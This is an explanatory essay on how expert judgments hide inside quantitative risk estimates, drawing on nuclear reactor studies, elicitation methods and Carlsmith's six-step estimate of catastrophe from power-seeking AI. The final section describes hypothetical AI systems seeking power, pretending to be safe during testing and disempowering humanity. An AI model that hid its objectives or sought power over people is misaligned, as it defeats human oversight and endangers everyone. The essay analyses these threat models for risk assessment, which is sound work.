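# Hidden expert judgments in quantitative arguments about AI risk

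## How a calculated risk figure can rest on opinion

Quantitative risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Analysts usually break the path to the harm into steps, put a number on each step and combine the numbers into one result, such as an expected loss per year. Nuclear and aerospace engineers developed the methods in the mid-twentieth century, and researchers, AI companies and governments are now trying to apply them to advanced AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model large-scale risks with "state of the art" methods. The code doesn't define those methods, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that the field has no consensus on them.

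The inputs to a risk model can come from experiments, historical records or expert opinion. There is little experimental or historical evidence about catastrophic risks from AI, so much of the input comes from opinion. A judgment parameter is a number or modeling choice that somebody sets by opinion rather than by measurement or derivation. It is a hidden judgment if a reader would mistake it for a measured or derived value, or would not notice it at all. A calculation can have no arithmetical errors and still depend almost entirely on judgment parameters.

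### An invented example

Suppose an analyst wants to know the expected yearly harm from one type of cyberattack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split such a risk into four factors, and the same four will do here with made-up numbers:

*expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

Without AI there are 100 criminal groups, each makes 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim $200,000. That gives 50 successful attacks and $10 million of harm a year.

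Now the groups get an AI system. Analysts call the resulting improvement in people's performance "uplift" and often write it as a ratio. Our analyst guesses that AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, the attempts per attacker by 2 and the chance of success by 2, but doesn't change the damage per successful attack. Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of 1.5 × 2 × 2 = 6, to $60 million.

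Nobody measured any of the three multipliers. A second analyst thinks they are all a little high and lowers each by a quarter, to 1.125, 1.5 and 1.5. Few readers would object to either set, but the second product is about 2.5, or $25 million a year. A third analyst who raises each guess by a quarter gets 11.7, or $117 million. These two results differ by a factor of more than four, despite mild disagreement about each input, because errors in the same direction compound when factors are multiplied. In a chain of ten factors, lowering each by a quarter would cut the result to about an eighteenth.

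The gap matters most when a decision depends on the figure. Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards once expected harm exceeds $50 million, a threshold that is itself someone's choice. Only the first analyst's estimate would trigger them, and that estimate would fall to exactly $50 million if the multiplier on success were 1.67 instead of 2. This is the break-even value, the value of one parameter at which the conclusion changes. An expert probably could not tell 1.67 from 2 by reflection alone.

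### Where judgment enters

The example already contains most of the kinds of judgment parameter that turn up in real arguments about AI risk.

| Kind | What somebody has to decide | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The level at which more safeguards become due; a capability threshold sets it by ability, test score or computing power | The $50 million line |
| Multiplier | How much AI improves on what people do without it | 1.5, 2 and 2 |
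| Base rate | How often the event happens, per year or per attempt, before AI enters the picture | 10 attempts a year, 5% success |
| Functional form | The shape of the equation that links the quantities | Multiplying four factors |
| Weights on rival methods | How much each expert or model counts when their answers differ | Whether to average the analysts, and how |
| Independence | Whether one quantity tends to be high when another is | Treating the multipliers as unrelated |
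| Later adjustment | What to add or subtract once the model has run | Halving the result because defenders will react |

People argue most about thresholds and multipliers, but less conspicuous choices, such as how much weight to give each analyst, can also decide the outcome. A plain average of the first two analysts' products, 6 and 2.5, is about 4.3, or $43 million, which is below the threshold. If the first analyst gets three times as much weight as the second, the average rises to 5.1, which is above it.

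An assumption of independence is harder to spot, because an analyst can make it just by leaving out the relationships between parameters. Suppose each multiplier is equally likely to be a quarter too high or a quarter too low. If the errors are unrelated, all three are too high one time in eight, and the average result is still sixfold. If they rise and fall together, the 11.7-fold outcome occurs half the time and the average is 7.1. The second assumption is often more realistic. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. They call the usual assumption of independence "rarely justified", but explain that modelers keep making it because five parameters have ten pairs that might be related, and ten parameters have forty-five. Somebody would have to estimate each relationship, probably by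 opinion again.

Some judgments look like minor procedural choices. To save their experts' time, Murray and colleagues did not ask about AI's effect on attack steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time without it. Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, this rule can hide only a small improvement per step, at most 1.18 times, although three such steps could compound to 1.6 times. They also gave every expert equal weight and set to zero a term for routes to success missing from the model. They disclose all of this in their paper, but someone who sees only the final dollar figure cannot know it.

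### Stated judgments, hidden judgments and measurements

A measured failure rate rests on counted failures. A lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* gives industry-wide records for equipment in nuclear plants. Emergency diesel generators failed 214 times in 75,452 trials, a rate of 0.28%, and standard statistics gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.25% to 0.32%. Explosive valves failed 3 times in 713 trials, a rate of 0.42%, with an interval from about 0.1% to 1.2%. The valves' interval is wider because there were fewer trials, and more trials would narrow it. Some judgment remains because the records pool many plants, and the lecture warns that pooling does not necessarily improve the estimate for the particular plant under study.

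Experts who present a probability as their own judgment do not claim to have such a record. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* offers a useful way to interpret the probabilities that experts supply.

According to that 2026 paper, such a number describes what an assessor believes, given what the assessor knows at the time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 AI risk experts, shows how to state such judgments along with their limits. It warns that the respondents specialize in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters, so their probabilities may be poorly calibrated, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers. Readers can use these warnings to decide how much to discount the results.

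A document may state that a number is a judgment, and the next document to use the number may leave that out. Suppose a briefing copies the "sixfold" from the invented example and labels it "modeled increase in cyber risk". Its readers can't see the three guesses behind the figure. Adding a range may not help, because a range around a guess looks like an interval around a failure rate. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that some work on advanced AI mentions scores with "little or no methodological explanation" of where they come from, and they caution that misused scores give a false sense of precision.

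Hidden judgments can push a risk estimate up or down. The invented model leaves out defenders, who would probably adapt, and this raises the estimate. It also assumes that AI never makes a successful attack more damaging, which lowers the estimate.

### Randomness, ignorance and simulated ranges

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) uses simple examples to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness, as in a fair coin toss, whose result no amount of study will reveal in advance. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that research could in principle change. A warning detector involves both. Engineers may not know its rate of false alarms, and even if they learn the rate, they cannot predict whether a false alarm will occur on a given day.

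If the true success rate in the invented example is 5%, 1,000 attempts produce 50 successes on average, and chance alone will move the yearly count between about 36 and 64. This random variation is modest compared with the effect of being wrong about the rate. The average would be 20 successes if the true rate were 2%, and 120 if it were 12%. For risks with little history, uncertainty about the rate is usually much larger than the random variation. More research may be worth waiting for when the rate is uncertain, but it is pointless when the only uncertainty is chance. Research does not always narrow the range, though. The National Academies note that it can uncover sources of uncertainty nobody had recognized.

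When analysts are unsure of a model's inputs, they commonly use a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges. In the attacker example, a computer would pick a value for each of the three multipliers, multiply them and record the product, perhaps 100,000 times. The analyst would then report the span that holds the middle 90% of the products. If each multiplier can lie anywhere within 25% of the first analyst's guess, with all values equally likely, that span runs from roughly 4 to 9. If each can lie within 50%, it runs from roughly 2 to 12.

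Between those two runs, someone entered wider ranges without learning anything new about attackers. Running the simulation a million times would make the ends of the resulting range more stable, but no closer to the truth. Although the simulation uses random draws, the spread of its results need not describe randomness in the world. Murray and colleagues say that in their simulation it reflects only ignorance about the parameters. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply the warning "garbage in, garbage out" to the method.

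A simulation's range reflects only the uncertainties entered into it. The simulation above holds damage at $200,000 throughout, so doubt about damage does not widen the range. PBL's *Strengths and limitations*, a guidance page on the method, lists as a weakness that it covers only uncertainties that someone can quantify and express as probabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lecture distinguishes doubt about a parameter's value from doubt about whether the model is right and doubt about whether it is complete. A simulation like this one covers only the first.

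The risk left out of a calculation can be larger than the calculated figure. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only if its main argument is correct. Suppose a calculation puts that probability at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed. If the true probability given such a flaw is one in ten thousand, the possible flaw contributes a risk of one in ten million. That is a hundred times the calculated figure, and it also depends on a judgment, since someone had to estimate the one in a thousand chance of a flaw.

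### Why AI risk depends so heavily on judgment

Modelers can check a flood model against records of past floods. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, so there are no such records of them, and Jackson and colleagues add that near misses are poorly documented. Ziosi and colleagues single out loss of control over AI systems as a risk with no relevant historical data. Records of cybercrime exist, but databases of software vulnerabilities typically omit whether AI played a part.

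The systems also change quickly, so an estimate tied to this year's models may be out of date before anyone can test it, and defenders change their behavior in the meantime. As AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, it also gets harder to observe what attackers would achieve without it, and therefore to estimate the base rate to which the multiplier applies. Jackson and colleagues think the only remedy may be to recruit participants and run experiments.

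Secrecy is another obstacle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of what developers know about their products is proprietary, and that commercial considerations make them reluctant to share their risk assessments. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which the technology changes faster than evidence about its risks emerges. Access to developers' information would not remove all the uncertainty, however. Touzet and colleagues stress that developers fit AI systems to data instead of designing them part by part, so even developers have no full blueprint from which to derive a system's behavior.

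Risk assessments in other fields also rely on expert judgment. European food safety assessors have far better data than is available for AI, yet their *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* still calls for expert judgments of probability in every assessment outside a class of standard ones. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they raised their concerns. On this view, AI differs from such cases only in degree, and any decision that cannot wait has to rely on imprecise, contested probabilities.

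### The case for using numbers anyway

Describing the risks in words instead of figures would keep the same judgments but make them harder to find. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, notes that one person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%. US intelligence guidelines try to fix such meanings, defining "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%, for example, but *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that readers often ignore guidelines of this type. If two experts agree that AI gives attackers "significant" help, one may mean 1.2 times and the other 5 times, and they may never discover the difference.

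Because their numbers are explicit, the analysts in the invented example can see that they accept the same base rates and the same equation and differ only over three multipliers. They can then ask which of the three an experiment could settle, or find the one that affects the result most through sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output changes when inputs or structure change. Where no experiment is possible, they can at least record the disagreement through structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining several experts' estimates.

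Numerical forecasts can also be shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly totals hardly move, its makers have good reason to revisit their estimates, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise could fit almost any outcome. Touzet and colleagues add that figures let decision-makers compare scenarios and direct safeguards to the step where AI helps attackers most. They also caution that people tend to give numbers more weight than they deserve, and that quantifying a risk "always involves a level of judgment".

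How much that judgment matters depends on the question. A safeguard that halves the attackers' success rate halves the expected harm under all three analysts' multipliers, so the analysts can agree on its proportional benefit without agreeing on the multipliers. Jackson and colleagues similarly observe that rival models may give very different estimates of total damage and still rank the available countermeasures in the same order. But whether harm exceeds $50 million depends on the multipliers, and a reader who cannot see them cannot check the answer.

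## Nuclear reactor risk studies, and how to ask experts for numbers

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster decades before AI researchers did. By 1975, commercial reactors in the United States had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, an accident in which the fuel overheats, melts and can release large amounts of radioactivity. That record ruled out very frequent accidents, but even if each reactor had a one in 1,000 chance of a core melt per year, there would have been about an 82% chance of seeing none in that time. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had therefore ordered a study to calculate the risk. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, earlier estimates had been wildly inconsistent, and Stephen Hanauer of the commission wondered, "Do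 we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which specialists usually call WASH-1400 after its report number, took three years, 70 person-years of effort and about $4 million. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it. The study puts the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. For the 100 reactors that the commission expected by about 1980, the central figure implied a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

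### From broken parts to a core melt

The engineers calculated this figure using two types of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches forward through the ways each safety system might respond. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backward to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

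In an invented plant, emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, or if the one valve they share sticks. Each pump fails on 1% of demands, so both fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of demands. The valve sticks on 0.1%, which brings the total to about 0.11%. If a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, this path leads to a core melt about once in 900,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team added up many such paths to get the probability of a core melt, which nobody guessed directly. The team had failure records for some parts, often from other industries. For other parts, engineers supplied a probability from experience.

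### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying the two pumps' failure rates assumes that the failures are unrelated, but a fire, an earthquake or a technician who makes the same mistake on both pumps can disable both. If one pump failure in ten also disables the other pump, both fail on about 0.1% of demands, and the second pump cuts the risk tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

Records of such joint failures were scarce, so Rasmussen's team calculated a lower and an upper bound for the probability and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) examined the calculation for three neighboring control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. The chance that a single rod fails is about one in 10,000.

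- **Lower bound:** the rods fail independently, so the chance that all three fail is (1/10,000)³, or one in a trillion.
- **Upper bound:** in one of every hundred cases where a rod fails, all three fail, which gives 1/100 × 1/10,000, or one in a million.
- **Geometric mean:** √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

An ordinary average of the same two bounds is one in 2 million, 500 times as high. The geometric mean also depends heavily on the lower bound, which Lewis and colleagues considered absurdly low. If the lower bound were one in 100 million, the geometric mean would rise a hundredfold, to one in 10 million, while the ordinary average would barely change. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

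The team justified using the geometric mean by assuming that the unknown probability followed a lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve when plotted on a scale of powers of ten. The geometric mean of two symmetrical bounds is the median of that distribution. But nobody had evidence that the distribution was lognormal or that the bounds were symmetrical. The median also doesn't reflect how high the probabilities in the upper half of the distribution are. If the bounds mark the 5th and 95th percentiles, the distribution's average is about seven in a million, which is higher than the upper bound.

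*Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) compared this rule with the beta factor method, using the case of an operator who may leave two valves closed after maintenance. If the chance of each error is *p*, the chance of both lies between *p*² and *p*, and the geometric mean of those bounds is *p* × √*p*. The beta factor method assumes that a fixed share of all failures has a common cause, and equipment records suggested a share of 10% to 20%. When *p* is 1%, the geometric mean gives 0.1% and the beta factor gives 0.1% to 0.2%. When *p* is 0.01%, the geometric mean gives one in a million and the beta factor gives 10 to 20 in a million. The two methods therefore disagree most about the most reliable equipment, which has the least data. Samanta and Mitra also doubted that the beta factor suited maintenance errors. They instead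 tried several probability curves and counted the spread of the answers as part of the uncertainty, which is a sensitivity analysis of the functional form.

### The Lewis review and the regulator's response

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation in 1975, set up the review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its members included past critics and defenders of the study. They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small. They declined to offer a replacement. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis replied "That's exactly right" when the interviewer asked whether the findings might be right with no way to measure whether they were.

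One example concerned a fire in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The last four working pressure-relief valves failed after five and a half hours because their shared air supply ran out. Rasmussen's team instead treated this as a random failure with an average waiting time of five and a half hours, and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor needed them more. Lewis and colleagues noted that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a tank of gas has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

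Other judgments made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The team made little allowance for operators improvising, although improvisation had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. The team also smoothed its results by adding 10% of the probability of neighboring categories of radioactive release to the probability of each category, which raised the estimated risk. Lewis and colleagues called the smoothing "plain wrong" and said it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

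The choice of experts mattered as well. To predict cancers after an accident, the team's health specialists assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cases, whatever the existing cancer rate. If radiation instead multiplies the existing rate, the predicted number of cancers rises by a factor of 1.5 to 4, depending on how long the effect lasts. Lewis and colleagues found that the specialists did not represent the full range of scholarly opinion and had therefore understated the uncertainty.

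The reviewers still considered experts' subjective probabilities necessary and appropriate. They observed that racetrack odds, which are also opinions, match the results well over time. But they complained that readers could not tell which numbers in the study came from experiments, which from models and which from opinion.

Reviewers closer to the industry agreed that the range was too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* draws on earlier work for the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body. It concludes that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. Wider error bars also raise the average if the median stays fixed. With a lognormal curve, an uncertainty factor of five puts the average at 1.6 times the median, and a factor of 30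 puts it at 8.5 times.

In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, in a statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The summary had told the public that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people, but that comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident. The commission also said that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's figure for overall risk. Staff could no longer use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, and they had to check how far past decisions had relied on those probabilities. They could still use the estimates to compare designs or rank accident sequences, as long as they kept the criticisms in mind. The commission supported wider use of the method where the data were good enough.

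### The five-plant study of 1990

The successor to WASH-1400 was NUREG-1150, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 study of severe accidents at five American plants. Critics of a 1987 draft had objected to how it used expert opinion, and the analysts replaced that part with a formal procedure. In June 1989 the commission convened a committee of reactor safety experts from the United States and abroad to review the new version.

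The analysts first chose questions that experiments or computer models could not settle and whose answers had a large effect on the risk estimates. They recruited a separate panel for each group of questions, drawing on national laboratories, universities, consultancies and the nuclear industry. Specialists in probability trained the panelists and used practice questions to show them how easily people state ranges that are too narrow.

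Panelists then heard the evidence and had time to do their own analyses. They split hard questions into easier ones. For instance, whether a containment building will fail depends on how much pressure an accident produces and how much the building can withstand. At a later meeting they compared their approaches, but each panelist gave their numbers in a separate interview, and the analysts recorded their reasons.

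Finally, the analysts averaged the panelists' probability distributions with equal weights and ran the results through the plant models in a form of Monte Carlo simulation. The averaging rule remained a judgment parameter. If one expert puts a probability at one in 100 and another puts it at one in 10,000, the ordinary average is about one in 200, close to the higher estimate, whereas the geometric mean is one in 1,000. But the rule was now stated openly, so a critic could apply a different one to the same recorded answers.

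*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites NUREG-1150, whose experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years, as an example of how much time and work rigorous elicitation takes.

### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

The standard procedures differ mainly in how they handle disagreement. The oldest is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the arguments behind unusually high and low answers, and the experts revise their estimates. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior figure to dominate, but experts may still move toward the middle simply because the other experts' answers are there. Lorenz and Fritz report that three rounds typically take three to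 four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, relies on a discussion led by a facilitator. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it. After training and a review of the evidence, each expert privately gives a plausible range, a median and usually quartiles, the values that divide the range into four equally likely parts. The facilitator turns each expert's answers into a probability curve and shows the curves to the group, which discusses why they differ. The experts then agree on one curve that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to them. This can resolve misunderstandings that averaging their answers would leave, but the result depends on the facilitator and on which experts argue well.

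Researchers in Australia developed IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. They see one another's anonymous answers and discuss the evidence and the wording of the question, then answer again in private. The analyst averages the second answers, so the experts don't have to agree.

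To make the ranges comparable, the analyst first rescales them to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess is 2, and the expert is 60% confident that the true value is between 1.5 and 3. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90/60, which gives 1.25 to 3.5. This assumes that ranges widen in proportion to confidence, which the expert may not believe.

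### Cooke's classical model

Delphi, SHELF and the usual version of IDEA do not test whether an expert estimates well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, added such a test in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). In his classical model, an analyst asks the experts seed questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not know them. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, and if the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

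The calibration score measures how well the expert's record fits that pattern. If *s* is the share of true answers in a band and *p* the share expected there, the mismatch is

*D = sum over the four bands of s × ln(s / p)*

The analyst multiplies *D* by twice the number of questions and looks up the result in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so 1 is the best score and a score near 0 is very poor.

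An expert could achieve good calibration with ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke added an information score that rewards narrower ranges. It uses almost the same formula, but *p* replaces *s*, and the fraction of the plausible scale that each band covers replaces the expected share. The analyst averages each expert's information score over the questions, multiplies the average by the calibration score to get a weight, and drops experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. In the full method, the analyst picks the cutoff that gives the combined panel the best score.

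Here is an invented panel that has answered ten seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For simplicity, each expert gives ranges of the same width for every question, and the cutoff is 0.05.

| Expert | Typical 5th percentile, median, 95th percentile | True answers in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 43% |
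| Baker | 35, 50, 65 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 57% |
| Clark | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

Clark's ranges were too narrow and missed six answers out of ten, so Clark gets no weight. Baker is less well calibrated than Adams but gets more weight for being more precise. The analyst then asks for the probability that a containment building fails at a certain pressure. Adams says 20%, Baker 40% and Clark 90%. Weighting all three equally gives 50%, and Cooke's weights give 31%.

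Ten questions is a small sample. If one more true answer had landed in Adams's top band instead of the one below it, Adams's calibration would have dropped to 0.31 and Adams's weight to 22%. The combined answer would have changed less, from 31% to 36%.

### Does weighting by performance help?

Early comparisons favored Cooke's weights, but they usually judged the weights on the same seed questions that had produced them. Robert Clemen raised this problem in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008). He held back one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest, and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke objected that this test is biased, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises the weight given to that expert's answer when the question is used as the test.

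Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a larger test in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), using 33 professional studies. On the original seed questions, performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of the studies. When Colson and Cooke calculated the weights from 80% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, performance weights did better in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in 1,000.

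However, the advantage came from precision. On questions not used to calculate the weights, the performance-weighted panels were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones but about twice as informative, and the test multiplied the two scores. That trade-off may be acceptable for a precise estimate, but someone who has to guard against a catastrophe may care more about whether the range contains the truth, and for that purpose these results are a reason to prefer equal weights.

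### Events with no suitable seed questions

Cooke's model needs questions that resemble the target and have known answers. In WASH-1400, engineers had no such questions for the probability that a reactor pressure vessel would burst. None ever had, so their estimate rested on no direct experience, and Lewis and colleagues advised extra caution with any result that depended on it. Many questions about AI also lack similar questions with known answers. Touzet and colleagues want AI risk models to use structured elicitation with calibration, but nobody can score experts on past AI catastrophes.

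Lorenz and Fritz replace human panelists with language models to estimate quantities in several subjects, including AI-aided cyberattacks. They propose two minimum tests for estimates that nobody can check directly. The estimator should be accurate and well calibrated on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should move in the right direction when someone adds or removes relevant evidence. Failing either test is disqualifying, but passing both does not prove that an estimate is right. When Lorenz and Fritz used language models to repeat earlier studies of human experts, including one on melting ice sheets, the simulated and human panels differed most on long-range extrapolations and open-ended counts, where every panel was also least certain.

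For AI, an analyst could weight experts by their answers to seed questions about unpublished test results or next quarter's cybercrime figures. The analyst would have to decide whether skill at those questions carries over to unprecedented events. A biologist might know little about AI test scores and still be the best judge of whether a novice could grow a virus. Weights based on the wrong questions are hidden judgments that look like measurements of expertise.

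A practical number of seed questions can show that an expert's ordinary ranges are too narrow, but it reveals very little about how well the expert estimates one-in-a-thousand risks. If an expert gives 20 unrelated events a chance of one in 1,000 each, and the true chance is one in 100, there is still about an 82% chance that none of them happens, so the test would probably miss a tenfold error.

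In such cases analysts can report each expert's answer alongside any average. They can also follow the advice of Lewis and colleagues to give bounds instead of a single number when data are lacking, and carry those bounds through the calculation. A rule that requires action when the chance of failure exceeds 10% leads to the same decision whichever expert on the invented panel is right, but if the threshold is 45%, the decision depends on how the experts are weighted.

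## Joseph Carlsmith's six-step estimate of catastrophe from power-seeking AI

Reactor analysts had failure records for at least some parts, but anyone estimating the risk of AI systems taking power from people has to rely on judgment for every number. One of the most discussed attempts is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote as a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability that AI systems with the wrong objectives will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith uses that term for an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures, whether or not everyone dies.

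### The six steps

The estimate concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand the world well enough to see what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps have happened.

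| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
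| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first number comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't argue for in the report. He drew on Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion, and he invites readers to substitute their own figure. He chose the second number because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks people want done. He leaves 20% for the possibility that collections of narrow systems do those tasks instead.

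Carlsmith was much less sure about step 3. Developers select AI systems for measurable behavior but don't directly control or understand the resulting objectives, which makes a fully safe system hard to build. But training strongly against visible power-seeking might remove most of it, tests would expose many faults before release, and companies have reasons not to release a system they distrust. A system could pretend to be safe, but he thought this would require a fairly specific pattern of incentives.

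If steps 2 and 3 hold, flawed systems exist that are tempting to use, and Carlsmith expected the least careful developers to use them and their competitors to follow. He gave step 4 only 65% because smaller accidents might come first and prompt a response. Step 5 requires much more than the $1 trillion in damage in step 4, which is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and the world might still recover control. He gave step 6 the highest probability, but writes of it, "I haven't thought about this one very much".

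Carlsmith openly presents these probabilities as judgments. He calls them subjective and unstable, and reports that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he entered low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six steps.

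In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the steps, so a reader can't tell which judgments changed. Doubling either of the 40% figures would bring the estimate above 10%, and so would increasing each of the first five figures by about 15%, for example from 40% to 46%. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain and keeps his other four figures gets 9.9%.

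### Which numbers matter in a product

Carlsmith's multiplication uses a standard rule of probability:

*P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)*

The rule is exact as long as the second number is the probability of B given that A has happened. The steps don't need to be independent.

Halving any step's probability halves the final estimate, whether that probability is 95% or 40%, so a step's importance depends on how far its probability could reasonably move. Each probability can rise by a smaller factor than it can fall, because it cannot exceed 100%. Raising step 6 from 95% to 100% would increase Carlsmith's result only from 5.1% to 5.4%, while raising step 5 from 40% to 100% would increase it to 12.8%.

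Logarithms make the comparison precise, because they turn a product into a sum. If the errors in the factors are independent, then

*variance of ln(product) = sum of the variances of ln(each factor)*

Suppose one step is uncertain by a factor of 2 and the other five by a factor of 1.2 each, with each factor representing one standard deviation of the logarithm. The total variance is (ln 2)² + 5 × (ln 1.2)², or 0.48 + 0.17 = 0.65, which makes the product uncertain by a factor of about 2.2. Research that settled the most uncertain step would cut this factor to 1.5, while settling any one of the others would leave it at about 2.2.

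### What the invited reviewers said

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews of the report. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* lists overall estimates from 12 reviewers, ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a factor of more than three million. The median is just under 3% and the average about 17%. Six of the reviews show how differently people estimated the probabilities of the same steps.

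| Reviewer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
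| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Wallace and the software engineer both estimated 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone could build such systems by 2070. The engineer thought they would very likely be feasible but expected early warnings to prevent a disaster. If someone built such a system tomorrow, Wallace's estimate would rise tenfold, while the engineer's would hardly change.

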